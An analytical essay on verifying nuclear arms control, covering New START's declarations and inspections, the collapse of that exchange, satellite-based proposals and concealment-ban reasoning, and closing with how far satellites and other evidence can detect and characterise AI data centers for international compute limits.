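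Who chooses the site matters as much as the display itself. A host that picks the base and the day can arrange for the right number of launchers to be there, but if the other side picks, the host has to keep its declaration accurate everywhere or risk exposure.

States also had to eliminate weapons in ways that let satellites see the result. In the early 1990s, the United States laid out dismantled B-52 bombers in the open under START I. New START later required a state eliminating a bomber to cut up the fuselage and leave it exposed for at least 60 days. To eliminate a silo, a state had to remove the door, then excavate the hole and fill it in.

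New START, which entered into force in February 2011, combined these methods with far more detailed declarations. According to Morić and Korda, each side supplied the coordinates of its missile, submarine and bomber bases, site diagrams, and the types, numbers and assigned locations of its weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the first report was due within 45 days, with updates every six months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* gives the first totals, and Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* gives the Russian figures for March 2022.

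| | Limit from February 2018 | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,474 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 526 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 761 |

At the start, Russia was below two of the three limits, while the United States exceeded all three. The warhead figures are simplified because each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

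Between the six-monthly updates, each side notified the other when a new launcher left the factory, when a weapon moved to another base, and when a missile was loaded into a launcher or removed from one. Each side also had to report any of its bombers that spent more than 24 hours at an undeclared base. The other side could use these notices to answer questions like the one about the eight misplaced launchers in the invented example.

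Each missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, a code that inspectors could compare with the declared data. Satellites may count one launcher twice if it moves between photographs, and a state could try to pass off two launchers as one. Suppose a state declares 90 launchers but keeps 100 at its declared bases, ten of them without valid codes. Inspectors who read the codes on ten launchers picked at random would have about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one without a valid code. Over three such visits, the chance would be about 96 percent. Both estimates assume that the state leaves the illegal launchers where inspectors can pick them.

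After inspectors named the base they wanted to see, the host state had an hour before it had to stop vehicles from leaving. Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough for Russia to move its mobile launchers out, as American inspectors noticed.

Under New START, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose a missile and the host opened its front end, keeping the warheads under a cover that hid their design. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the number with the declared one. If the host said that an object under the cover was not nuclear, they could check it with radiation detectors. The other eight inspections covered such things as launchers without missiles and weapons that the owner had converted or eliminated.

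The treaty did not limit non-deployed warheads, and inspectors could not enter the sites where they were stored. Russian inspectors also complained that the hard covers on American Trident II missiles could hide more than the permitted eight warheads.

The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports totals of 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications, or about six notifications a day. At 18 inspections each per year, the two sides could make 324 in nine years, so they used almost their entire allowance until inspections stopped in 2020.

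Morić and Korda note that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly. The inspections mainly made it risky to falsify declarations. A few visits a year cannot confirm a whole arsenal, but a state that does not know which missile inspectors will choose has reason to declare them all accurately. The inspections depended on the data exchange, because a count of three bumps is informative only if the host has already declared a number for that missile.

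### How the exchange broke down

The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia turned back an American inspection team, according to The Washington Times (2023). On January 31, 2023, the State Department accused Russia of violating New START by refusing inspections. This was the first time the United States had accused Russia of violating the treaty, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

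The charge was about access, not about Russia having too many weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant. The department could not be precise without inspections.

Three weeks later Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" while trying to get into Russian nuclear facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists the terms for resuming: an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms talks. By March Russia had stopped sending the notifications that the treaty required.

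By June 1 the United States had responded by withholding its own data, notifications and telemetry. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries continued to give notice of ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires.

The United States then had to judge Russian compliance almost entirely through NTM, which tested how much satellites could do without a data exchange. In January 2025 the State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. But it also wrote that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. Satellites had tracked launchers well, since these are large and slow to build, but left real doubt about how many warheads the missiles carried.

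That doubt matters because both countries can add warheads to existing missiles much faster than they can build new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could put about 400 more warheads on its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 more on its submarines. The United States could at most double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles, though that would take years.

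On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded "like a good idea" but had not formally accepted it when New START expired on February 5, 2026. That day Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

News outlets reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal understanding to keep observing the limits. But on February 17 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had said a few days earlier that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. At most, the two countries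 had made separate statements of restraint, with no data to support either.

The United States and Russia had made no new arrangement by late November 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cites a source who told the Russian newspaper in August that there was no dialogue with Washington on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

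The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or with China as well. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) also reports that he thought the leaders' talks might bring a detailed discussion closer.

### A proposal for inspections without inspectors

Three months before New START expired, Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to restore some of its verification without on-site inspections. They judge that Russia will not accept regular inspections in the near future, so they rely on what they call "cooperative technical means". Older treaties mostly required a state to leave the other side's satellites alone and avoid hiding things from them, and under the proposal it would also actively make its weapons easier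 for them to observe.

The United States and Russia would first restore the basis for comparison by reaffirming New START's limits, resuming exchanges of data and notifications, and again promising not to interfere with each other's national technical means. They could do this by treaty or by an informal arrangement that needs no ratification and that other nuclear states could join.

**Opening silo doors.** The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time when one of its satellites was due overhead, and the host would open the silo's door. The same procedure could work for the launch tubes of a submarine in port. Satellite images can already show the inside of an open silo, but it is less certain that they can show whether it holds a missile.

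Morić and Korda could not tell from 30-centimeter commercial images whether the bumps in a submarine's open tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites are sharper, and a secret American image that Trump published in 2019 suggested a resolution of 10 centimeters or better. A host could still put an inflatable dummy in a silo or cover a real missile, so the proposal suggests painting missiles in distinctive colors, lighting the silos and placing radar reflectors in empty ones.

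Satellites could also watch for crews loading missiles between the scheduled openings. Morić and Korda cite an estimate from Sandia National Laboratories that loading a large Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours, so the monitoring side needs images more often than every 12 hours. If its satellites passed every 15 hours, a crew that knew the schedule could start just after one pass and finish three hours before the next. Radar satellites help because they work at night and through clouds. A state could disguise the loading as maintenance, but an unusual amount of maintenance would look suspicious.

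**Markings readable from space.** Each bomber would carry a code on its wings or fuselage showing its type and home base, and mobile launchers would carry one while at their bases. Satellites could then read identifiers that inspectors had to read up close under New START. If the same code appeared at two distant bases on the same day, the monitoring side would know that one was a copy.

For a launcher that could not carry a code, the host could use a simple mark for each base and remove it before a patrol. Satellites could then count the launchers but not tell them apart. The markings need to be large. Nuclear-capable B-52s, for example, have a fin about 30 centimeters long on each side of the fuselage to distinguish them from the others, and each fin would be a single pixel in a good commercial image.

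The simplest way to count warheads is to assign a fixed number to every missile of a type, as New START did for bombers. This would make the total easy to check, but the number would be hard to choose. The United States has 400 deployed ICBMs with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three. If each missile counted as one warhead, the United States could go from 400 warheads to 800 without changing its declared total. If each counted at its maximum, the United States would use up part of its 1,550-warhead limit on warheads it had not mounted. SALT II's counting rule for MIRVs took the second, more cautious approach.

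Alternatively, the host could uncover the front end of a chosen missile while a satellite passes. Morić and Korda acknowledge that the satellite could not distinguish real warheads from dummies, but dummies would make the host's force look larger than it was, so the count would still give an upper limit on real warheads. To cheat, the host would have to show too few warheads, for example by removing some before the satellite arrived. The proposal relies on short notice to prevent this.

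Morić and Korda also suggest ways to monitor stored and short-range weapons, which New START did not limit. Hosts could put concrete blocks in front of bunker doors, so that moving a warhead would require heavy equipment. They could also lay metal chains across access roads. A truck would shift the chains, and a radar satellite could detect the change on its next pass even if it had missed the truck.

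Much of the evidence could come from commercial satellites, so a government could publish it without describing a secret satellite. The need to describe one was the obstacle to publishing evidence in the 1984 jamming dispute.

Morić and Korda concede that their system would at first be less likely to detect violations than one with inspectors, and that it could miss cheating that involved only a few weapons. They expect it to approach New START's effectiveness as observers learn each side's normal patterns. That seems plausible for launchers and bombers but less plausible for warheads, because inspectors could use radiation detectors to check objects declared non-nuclear, and satellites cannot do this.

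The more serious objection is that the plan needs the cooperation that is now missing. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) argues that arms control procedures rest on political foundations outside the agreements themselves, and that New START's were fragile from the start. The record since 2023 supports this. Russia stopped the data exchange and notifications as well as the inspections, although the data exchange and notifications did not require it to admit foreigners to its bases. A system without inspectors would therefore remove only one Russian objection. In February 2026 Ryabkov said that Moscow wanted "far-reaching shifts" in American policy toward Russia before any strategic dialogue.

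Morić and Korda can fairly reply that an informal agreement is easier to enter than a treaty, and that the launch notices have survived the breakdown. They also think that a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. That inference works only after a state has agreed to cooperate, so a government that never accepted the silo openings reveals little by refusing them.

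UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes an approach that needs less agreement. A state would make a commitment on its own, such as a limit on its deployed silo-based missiles, and publish a procedure that lets others check it with commercial satellites. The state could begin without waiting for its rival, but could also abandon the commitment at any time.

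## What the promises add when each side sees only its own evidence

A government willing to break a limit on missiles is probably also willing to hide them, even if it has promised not to. A skeptic can therefore ask what a ban on concealment achieves if only states with nothing to hide obey it.

The ban works mainly by changing how those honest states behave. Governments cover things for ordinary reasons, such as bad weather or a general habit of secrecy. As long as honest states do this freely, an observer learns very little from seeing a cover. If the ban leads most of them to leave their sites open, the covers that remain are much more likely to hide a violation.

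### What a cover reveals, in numbers

Suppose 1,000 states have accepted a limit on some weapon and 100 of them are cheating. Before looking at any site, an observer would put the chance that a given state is cheating at 10 percent. The observer's satellites detect 90 percent of violations in the open and 30 percent of those under cover.

Without a ban on concealment, half of the honest states and 90 percent of the cheats cover their sites. With a ban, 5 percent of the honest states and half of the cheats do. (All the numbers are invented.)

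| | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Honest states with covers | 450 | 45 |
| Cheats with covers | 90 | 50 |
| Share of covers that hide cheating | 90 ÷ 540 = 17% | 50 ÷ 95 = 53% |
| Covered violations caught | 30% of 90 = 27 | 30% of 50 = 15 |
| Open violations caught | 90% of 10 = 9 | 90% of 50 = 45 |
| Violations caught, out of 100 | 36 | 60 |

A cover raises the observer's suspicion from 10 percent to 17 percent without the ban and to 53 percent with it. The ban also cuts the number of covers to investigate from 540 to 95 and raises the chance of catching a violation from 36 to 60 percent.

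The 53 percent depends mostly on how honest states behave. If the cheats ignore the ban, as the skeptic expects, and 90 of them still use covers, the share of covers that hide cheating rises to 67 percent (90 of 135). But if 20 percent of honest states keep their covers instead of 5 percent, the share falls to 22 percent (50 of 230), which is hardly better than having no ban. The 1972 exemption for current practices had this drawback, since it let honest shipyards keep their roofs.

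The starting estimate matters too. If only 1 percent of the states were cheating, the chance that a state using a cover was cheating would be about 9 percent even with the ban, so most covers would still be innocent.

The rise in detection from 36 to 60 percent is more fragile, because it depends on half of the cheats leaving their sites open. A cheat that compared only a 30 percent risk under a cover with a 90 percent risk in the open would always choose the cover. It would leave its site open only if the cover were likely to expose it in some other way. For the two choices to be equally risky, that would have to happen in about 86 percent of the cases that the satellites missed (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.86 = 0.90). Few governments could make covers that risky to use, and the risk depends on what the observing state does when it sees one.

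### Accusing without showing the evidence

Responding to a suspected violation is difficult under private monitoring, where each party has evidence of the other's conduct that the other does not see. A complaint may expose the source of the evidence. American officials faced this problem when the Soviet commissioner asked which missile data they could not read. The accused also cannot examine the evidence, so an innocent government cannot point out mistakes in it, and a guilty one can dismiss the charge as an invention.

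Responding in silence is worse. Suppose a government wrongly concludes that its rival is cheating and secretly builds extra missiles. If the rival finds them, it sees an unprovoked violation and may retaliate. If two honest states each have a 2 percent chance per year of making such a mistake, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one of them makes it within ten years (1 − 0.98²⁰). The 2 percent figure is also invented, and the calculation holds only if the mistakes are independent. If every mistake led to secret retaliation, about a third of such agreements would be violated within a decade even though neither side had cheated first.

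In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. They think a properly equipped international organization can help by analyzing the intelligence and acting on it while keeping it secret.

*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) describes a similar division of labor. National agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while international bodies have the legitimacy to send inspectors to check those signs. Sharing intelligence is risky for both, but Acton finds that it has become more common, particularly in the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation of Iran.

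Washington and Moscow had no such intermediary, so any evidence an American official presented in the Standing Consultative Commission went directly to the side being accused.

A ban on visible concealment avoids part of this difficulty, because a government can complain about a cover without revealing much. When the United States objected in 1977 to the net over a Soviet test silo, the Soviet government already knew the net was there, so the two sides could argue about its purpose without first agreeing on the facts.

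The complaint can also produce new evidence, because an innocent state usually loses little by removing the cover. Suppose the observer in the example complains about all 95 covers, and 90 percent of the honest states and 40 percent of the cheats remove them. About 35 covers remain, of which 30 hide violations, so the probability that a state is cheating rises from 53 to 87 percent if it refuses. The 20 cheats that comply must expose their sites or first move what they were hiding. Some may already have finished the work under the cover, as critics suspected in 1977.

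This advantage shrinks when the accuser has to prove that the concealment did harm, as the United States found with coded telemetry under SALT II. A simple prohibition, such as START I's ban on nearly all telemetry encryption, therefore protects the monitoring state's secrets better than one that depends on the concealment's effect.

A government usually reveals more about its own systems when it complains about interference than when it complains about a cover, because the evidence of interference is often in its own recordings. The Al Majalla article on saving arms control with satellites suggests fitting new satellites with cheap sensors that detect possible interference. A network would compare the sensors' reports with actual losses of service and send confirmed cases either to a public website run by a treaty organization or to an association of satellite operators. A government could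 then cite a published record without disclosing anything about its secret satellites. The network would not help if the jammer had disturbed only a secret satellite.

### When monitoring exposes too much

Even a government that intends to comply may refuse to let others watch closely, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how best to bomb it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that each side must be likely enough to detect the other's cheating. It also has to meet a security requirement, which is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching side would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the agreement.

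Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a small discount on future gains, the state that might arm has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

- λ (lambda) is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the watching state detects a round of arming.
- G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished.
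- k is the cost of the attempt.
- S is what the agreement saves the two sides by sparing them an arms race or a war. It is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance.

The cheating state loses its reward if the watching state detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known. The bracket on the left is the sum of these two probabilities.

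With the invented values λ = 10 percent, G = 60, k = 1 and S = 10, the right side is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The left side reaches 5 when the chance of detection is about 44 percent. Cheating is therefore worthwhile at the earlier example's 36 percent, where the left side is 4.24, but not at 60 percent, where it is 6.4.

This comparison overstates the effect of the concealment ban, because 60 percent is an average and a cheat that keeps its cover faces a risk of only 30 percent. With these numbers, the ban can still deter cheating even if every cheat would use a cover, as long as complaints about covers raise the total risk of exposure to 44 percent. They do so if they expose the cheat in about one in five of the cases that the satellites miss (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44).

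Real agreements probably need a wider margin, since the model leaves out private monitoring. It assumes that both states see the same signal and that the signal never falsely indicates a violation. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying.

Coe and Vaynman call an agreement "closed" if each side relies on its own intelligence and "open" if the state being watched helps, for example by admitting inspectors. They class SALT I as a closed deal, which became possible because satellites had improved since similar talks failed in 1964. But they also count carrying out certain activities without concealment as help. On that definition, the concealment ban made each country slightly more open, because it made the other side's satellites more effective, even though it didn't require admitting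 inspectors.

The model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible and detection would never have to be certain. The difficulty arises when one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington was asking for seven. Inspectors could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The disagreement over inspections helps explain why the Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed later that year, left out underground tests.

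In Iraq the same conflict contributed to a war. To confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding the weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of these sites. High-level American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

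Coe and Vaynman base this account largely on work by Gregory Koblentz, who used recordings of Saddam's meetings. It differs from the common view that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing. If they are right, Iraq resembled one of the 45 honest states in the example that keep a cover despite the ban. An observer who treats a 53 percent suspicion as proof will be wrong almost half the time, and will sometimes punish a state for protecting a different secret.

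Negotiators can sometimes get the evidence they need without exposing the secrets around it. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty included a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

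The trade-off is usually milder for a promise not to interfere with satellites, because the state doesn't have to let anyone in and the satellites will pass overhead anyway. It becomes serious when the weapons being watched are safe only if nobody can find them. A silo relies on its concrete for protection, but a truck-mounted missile on patrol relies on the enemy not knowing where it is. Satellites that could follow every such truck continuously would be excellent for verifying a limit on them, but would also supply an up-to-date list of targets. The state that owned the trucks would then have a strong reason to jam the satellites or hide the trucks, whatever it had promised.

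Earlier treaties kept this danger small by allowing cover in deployment areas and asking for displays at bases, and the film satellites of the early 1970s were too slow to follow a moving truck. Newer instruments may not be. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, examines small satellites, drones, artificial intelligence and digital additive manufacturing, and argues that technology that improves monitoring does not always make agreements easier. She asks three things about each technology:

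- how much it improves what a state can monitor on its own
- whether its user can demonstrate control over the information it collects
- how it affects concealment

The factory-gate sensor did well on the second question because its design limited what it could reveal. A group of small satellites would probably do well on the first but badly on the second, because its owner cannot easily prove that it photographed only the silos. Morić and Korda's proposal for inspections without inspectors faces the same tension. It aims to detect changes in nuclear posture immediately, and faster detection makes a satellite system more useful for targeting.

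Daley adds that the monitored state must also consider what a rival could learn later by analyzing stored data with better software. He expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt about its compliance, and the doubt leads its rival to demand more access. Daley bases this argument on past negotiations and has not measured the effect, but it helps explain why better sensors alone do not guarantee an agreement.

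Because of this trade-off, a non-interference promise fails when peacetime observation would let one side destroy much of the other's force. The trade-off is most dangerous in a crisis, when that advantage matters most. The Al Majalla article concedes that such a promise almost certainly cannot be enforced in wartime. In ordinary times a state gives up less by making the promise, since it can keep it while holding its jammers in reserve.

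### The narrow scope of the clauses

The promises also protect only the collection of evidence about what the treaty limits. Harris's *Breakout*, a secret draft that the RAND Corporation wrote for the American arms control agency around 1976, separates two tasks of intelligence. Verification checks whether the other side is complying. Warning looks for dangers that may grow even if both sides comply fully, or appear if one side suddenly abandons the limits.

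Harris argued that the clauses protected a "declining share" of the items that affected strategic stability. Negotiators tended to limit things that were easy to see, such as launchers. Breakthroughs in missile defense, better methods of finding submarines and more accurate warheads could matter more, but were largely outside the limits.

The draft gives examples of the decline but does not measure it, and it had not gone through RAND's usual review. Findings of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence give it some support. The committee recalled that the United States thought SALT I would prevent the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. Soviet engineers then fitted the SS-19, a much larger missile than the SS-11, into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. The United States had also let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines, partly because of their worse geographical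 position, but a new Soviet submarine missile had a longer range than expected, which offset some of that disadvantage. American satellites could provide a correct count of silos and submarines without revealing how their capabilities had changed.

The share of important activity that the promises protect depends on what each treaty limits, so it has not simply shrunk since 1976. SALT II limited throw-weight, for example, but New START did not. Two treaties can also protect the same instrument for different purposes. Harris noted that the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions extended protection to monitoring beyond American and Soviet territory, and that some of the systems it covered were also used to verify SALT.

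A broader promise would avoid the question that weakened the American case in 1984, which was what a satellite was looking at when someone jammed it. The Al Majalla article proposes a global treaty that would forbid peacetime interference with any government or commercial satellite, so an accuser would have to show only that interference had occurred. The treaty would not limit weapons, so China could join without accepting a cap on its nuclear forces.

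The broader promise would also require more of the states under observation, which would have to protect foreign reconnaissance of all their forces without getting any limit on their rivals' weapons in return. According to the article, Russia and China might object, partly because their commercial space industries are weaker than those of the United States and its allies. The article suggests that Washington could start with a smaller group of like-minded countries and build a norm that others eventually adopt. Those countries are the least likely to jam one another's satellites, so at first the treaty would add little protection against the states that worry its supporters most.

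## What can be observed of AI data centers

The 1972 promises were useful because satellites could already count most of what the two agreements limited. Whether similar promises would help with AI depends on how much outsiders can learn about AI compute, meaning the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the processing they supply. The chips are small and sit indoors, and a chip looks the same whether its work is forbidden or permitted.

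### What a rule on AI compute would need to know

Most proposed rules concern training, the long computation that creates a model, rather than inference, which is running the finished model for users. Training is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four would prohibit training above a ceiling, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP depending on the proposal.

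To check a ceiling, a government would have to know where the other side keeps its large groups of chips, how many there are and what they are computing. It would also have to track new chips as factories make them.

The size of group that matters depends on the ceiling. Analysts count different makes of chip in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group studies data centers, one H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision common in training. At that speed, a group of chips would reach the ceilings in the following times:

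| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 days | 1.6 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

Real training would take perhaps two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Even so, enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁷ mainly requires finding sites with tens of thousands of chips, while a site with 1,000 chips could exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ within weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments would have to lower any ceiling over time, because better algorithms reach the same capabilities with less compute.

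### Buildings, power and cooling

A large AI data center needs equipment that usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the electricity grid. The building itself is weaker evidence. A building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

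A substation gives a rough idea of how much electricity a site can draw. At the Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts (MW) for one substation. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists saw another of about the same size in the images and inferred a similar capacity, which matched the additional 150 MW that the owner, Elon Musk's xAI, had requested. But a substation may also serve a neighboring factory, and in China it often stands inside a building.

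Cooling equipment is more informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's model estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and width of its fans, multiplies by the number of units, and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment. One building at a Google site in Omaha had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

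The estimates are not always that accurate. Epoch AI initially misidentified the type of cooler at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. It now thinks about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 500 MW would usually have between 360 and 700 MW. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

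Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW, so it has roughly two and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger. An observer who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong chips could be wrong by that factor.

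Analysts can reduce these errors by comparing independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the site's power in June 2026 at about 830 MW from a company filing, 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the gas turbines that supply it.

Images can also expose false announcements, much as they could be used to check a state's declarations about its launchers. In April 2025 the company building a large data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken less than three weeks earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished. In Memphis, aerial photographs from the same spring showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, where the company had permits for 15.

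It is harder to see whether a finished site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* satellite page treats one building as operational partly because some of its cooling fans left colored streaks in the image, a sign that they were turning. A running data center may also stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips work around the clock. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks is probably fine enough to show useful detail.

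Electricity records show how much power a site actually uses over time. A data center's consumption is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also run day and night, and a rival government is unlikely to hand over its utilities' records.

### How small a site outsiders could find

The largest AI data centers are easy to spot because of their size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 was second, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. The site figures are capacities, and actual use may be lower.

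Epoch AI estimates that its public data center database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, and that the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably missing because Epoch AI concentrates on sites of 100 MW or more and on the United States, not because it is secret.

Public records are thinner outside the United States. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 193 countries for projects up to late 2024 and found 775 non-U.S. projects. Most did not publish chip counts, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53 percent of them. They also warn that deliberate underreporting by some governments leaves gaps in the data, especially on China.

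Koopmanschap and Barten provide the newest published estimates of how small a site outsiders could find if its owner was not trying to hide it. They combine data on cooling equipment with an earlier count of the world's data centers:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outside signs | Data centers at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 335 to 1,325 |
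| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of many commercial buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

They conclude that outsiders could still find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly with satellites, but that smaller sites would be much harder to detect. The conclusion depends heavily on one test, in which a program by Joshua Clymer sorted satellite images of buildings. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public images.

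The 10 MW floor would also become less reassuring as computing capacity per megawatt grows. According to Epoch AI, the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity every seven. If both trends continue and smaller sites follow them, the computing capacity of a 10 MW site will grow by about 40 percent a year, and satellites with the same detection ability would miss larger amounts of compute.

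Koopmanschap and Barten say that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They use production figures to set an upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Manufacturers had made about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, because a tenth of those chips could reach even the highest proposed ceiling within a few months.

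Combining different kinds of evidence helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. If satellites had a 60 percent chance of finding a certain site and reports from insiders had a 50 percent chance, at least one would succeed 80 percent of the time, provided that the two were independent. (These percentages are invented.)

### What stays invisible from outside

Even a complete map of data centers would not show what the chips were doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement. They judge that satellites could find large sites within a year, but that the images probably would not distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Distinguishing training from inference is harder still, because the same chips in the same building can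 do both.

Images do not show which developer is using a data center. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 2 and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as its user. Verifying an agreement that limited each developer separately would require this information, but the contracts behind such arrangements are often secret.

Developers can also split training across several sites. They used to need all the chips for a training run in one place, because the chips constantly exchange results. Newer methods reduce that traffic, so several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train one model together, and each group would leave weaker signs than a single large site.

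Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that several detection methods together would make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation stayed secret. That claim assumes governments are already tracking chips under an international AI agreement that MIRI has proposed, so it does not conflict with Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that small sites are hard to spot from outside.

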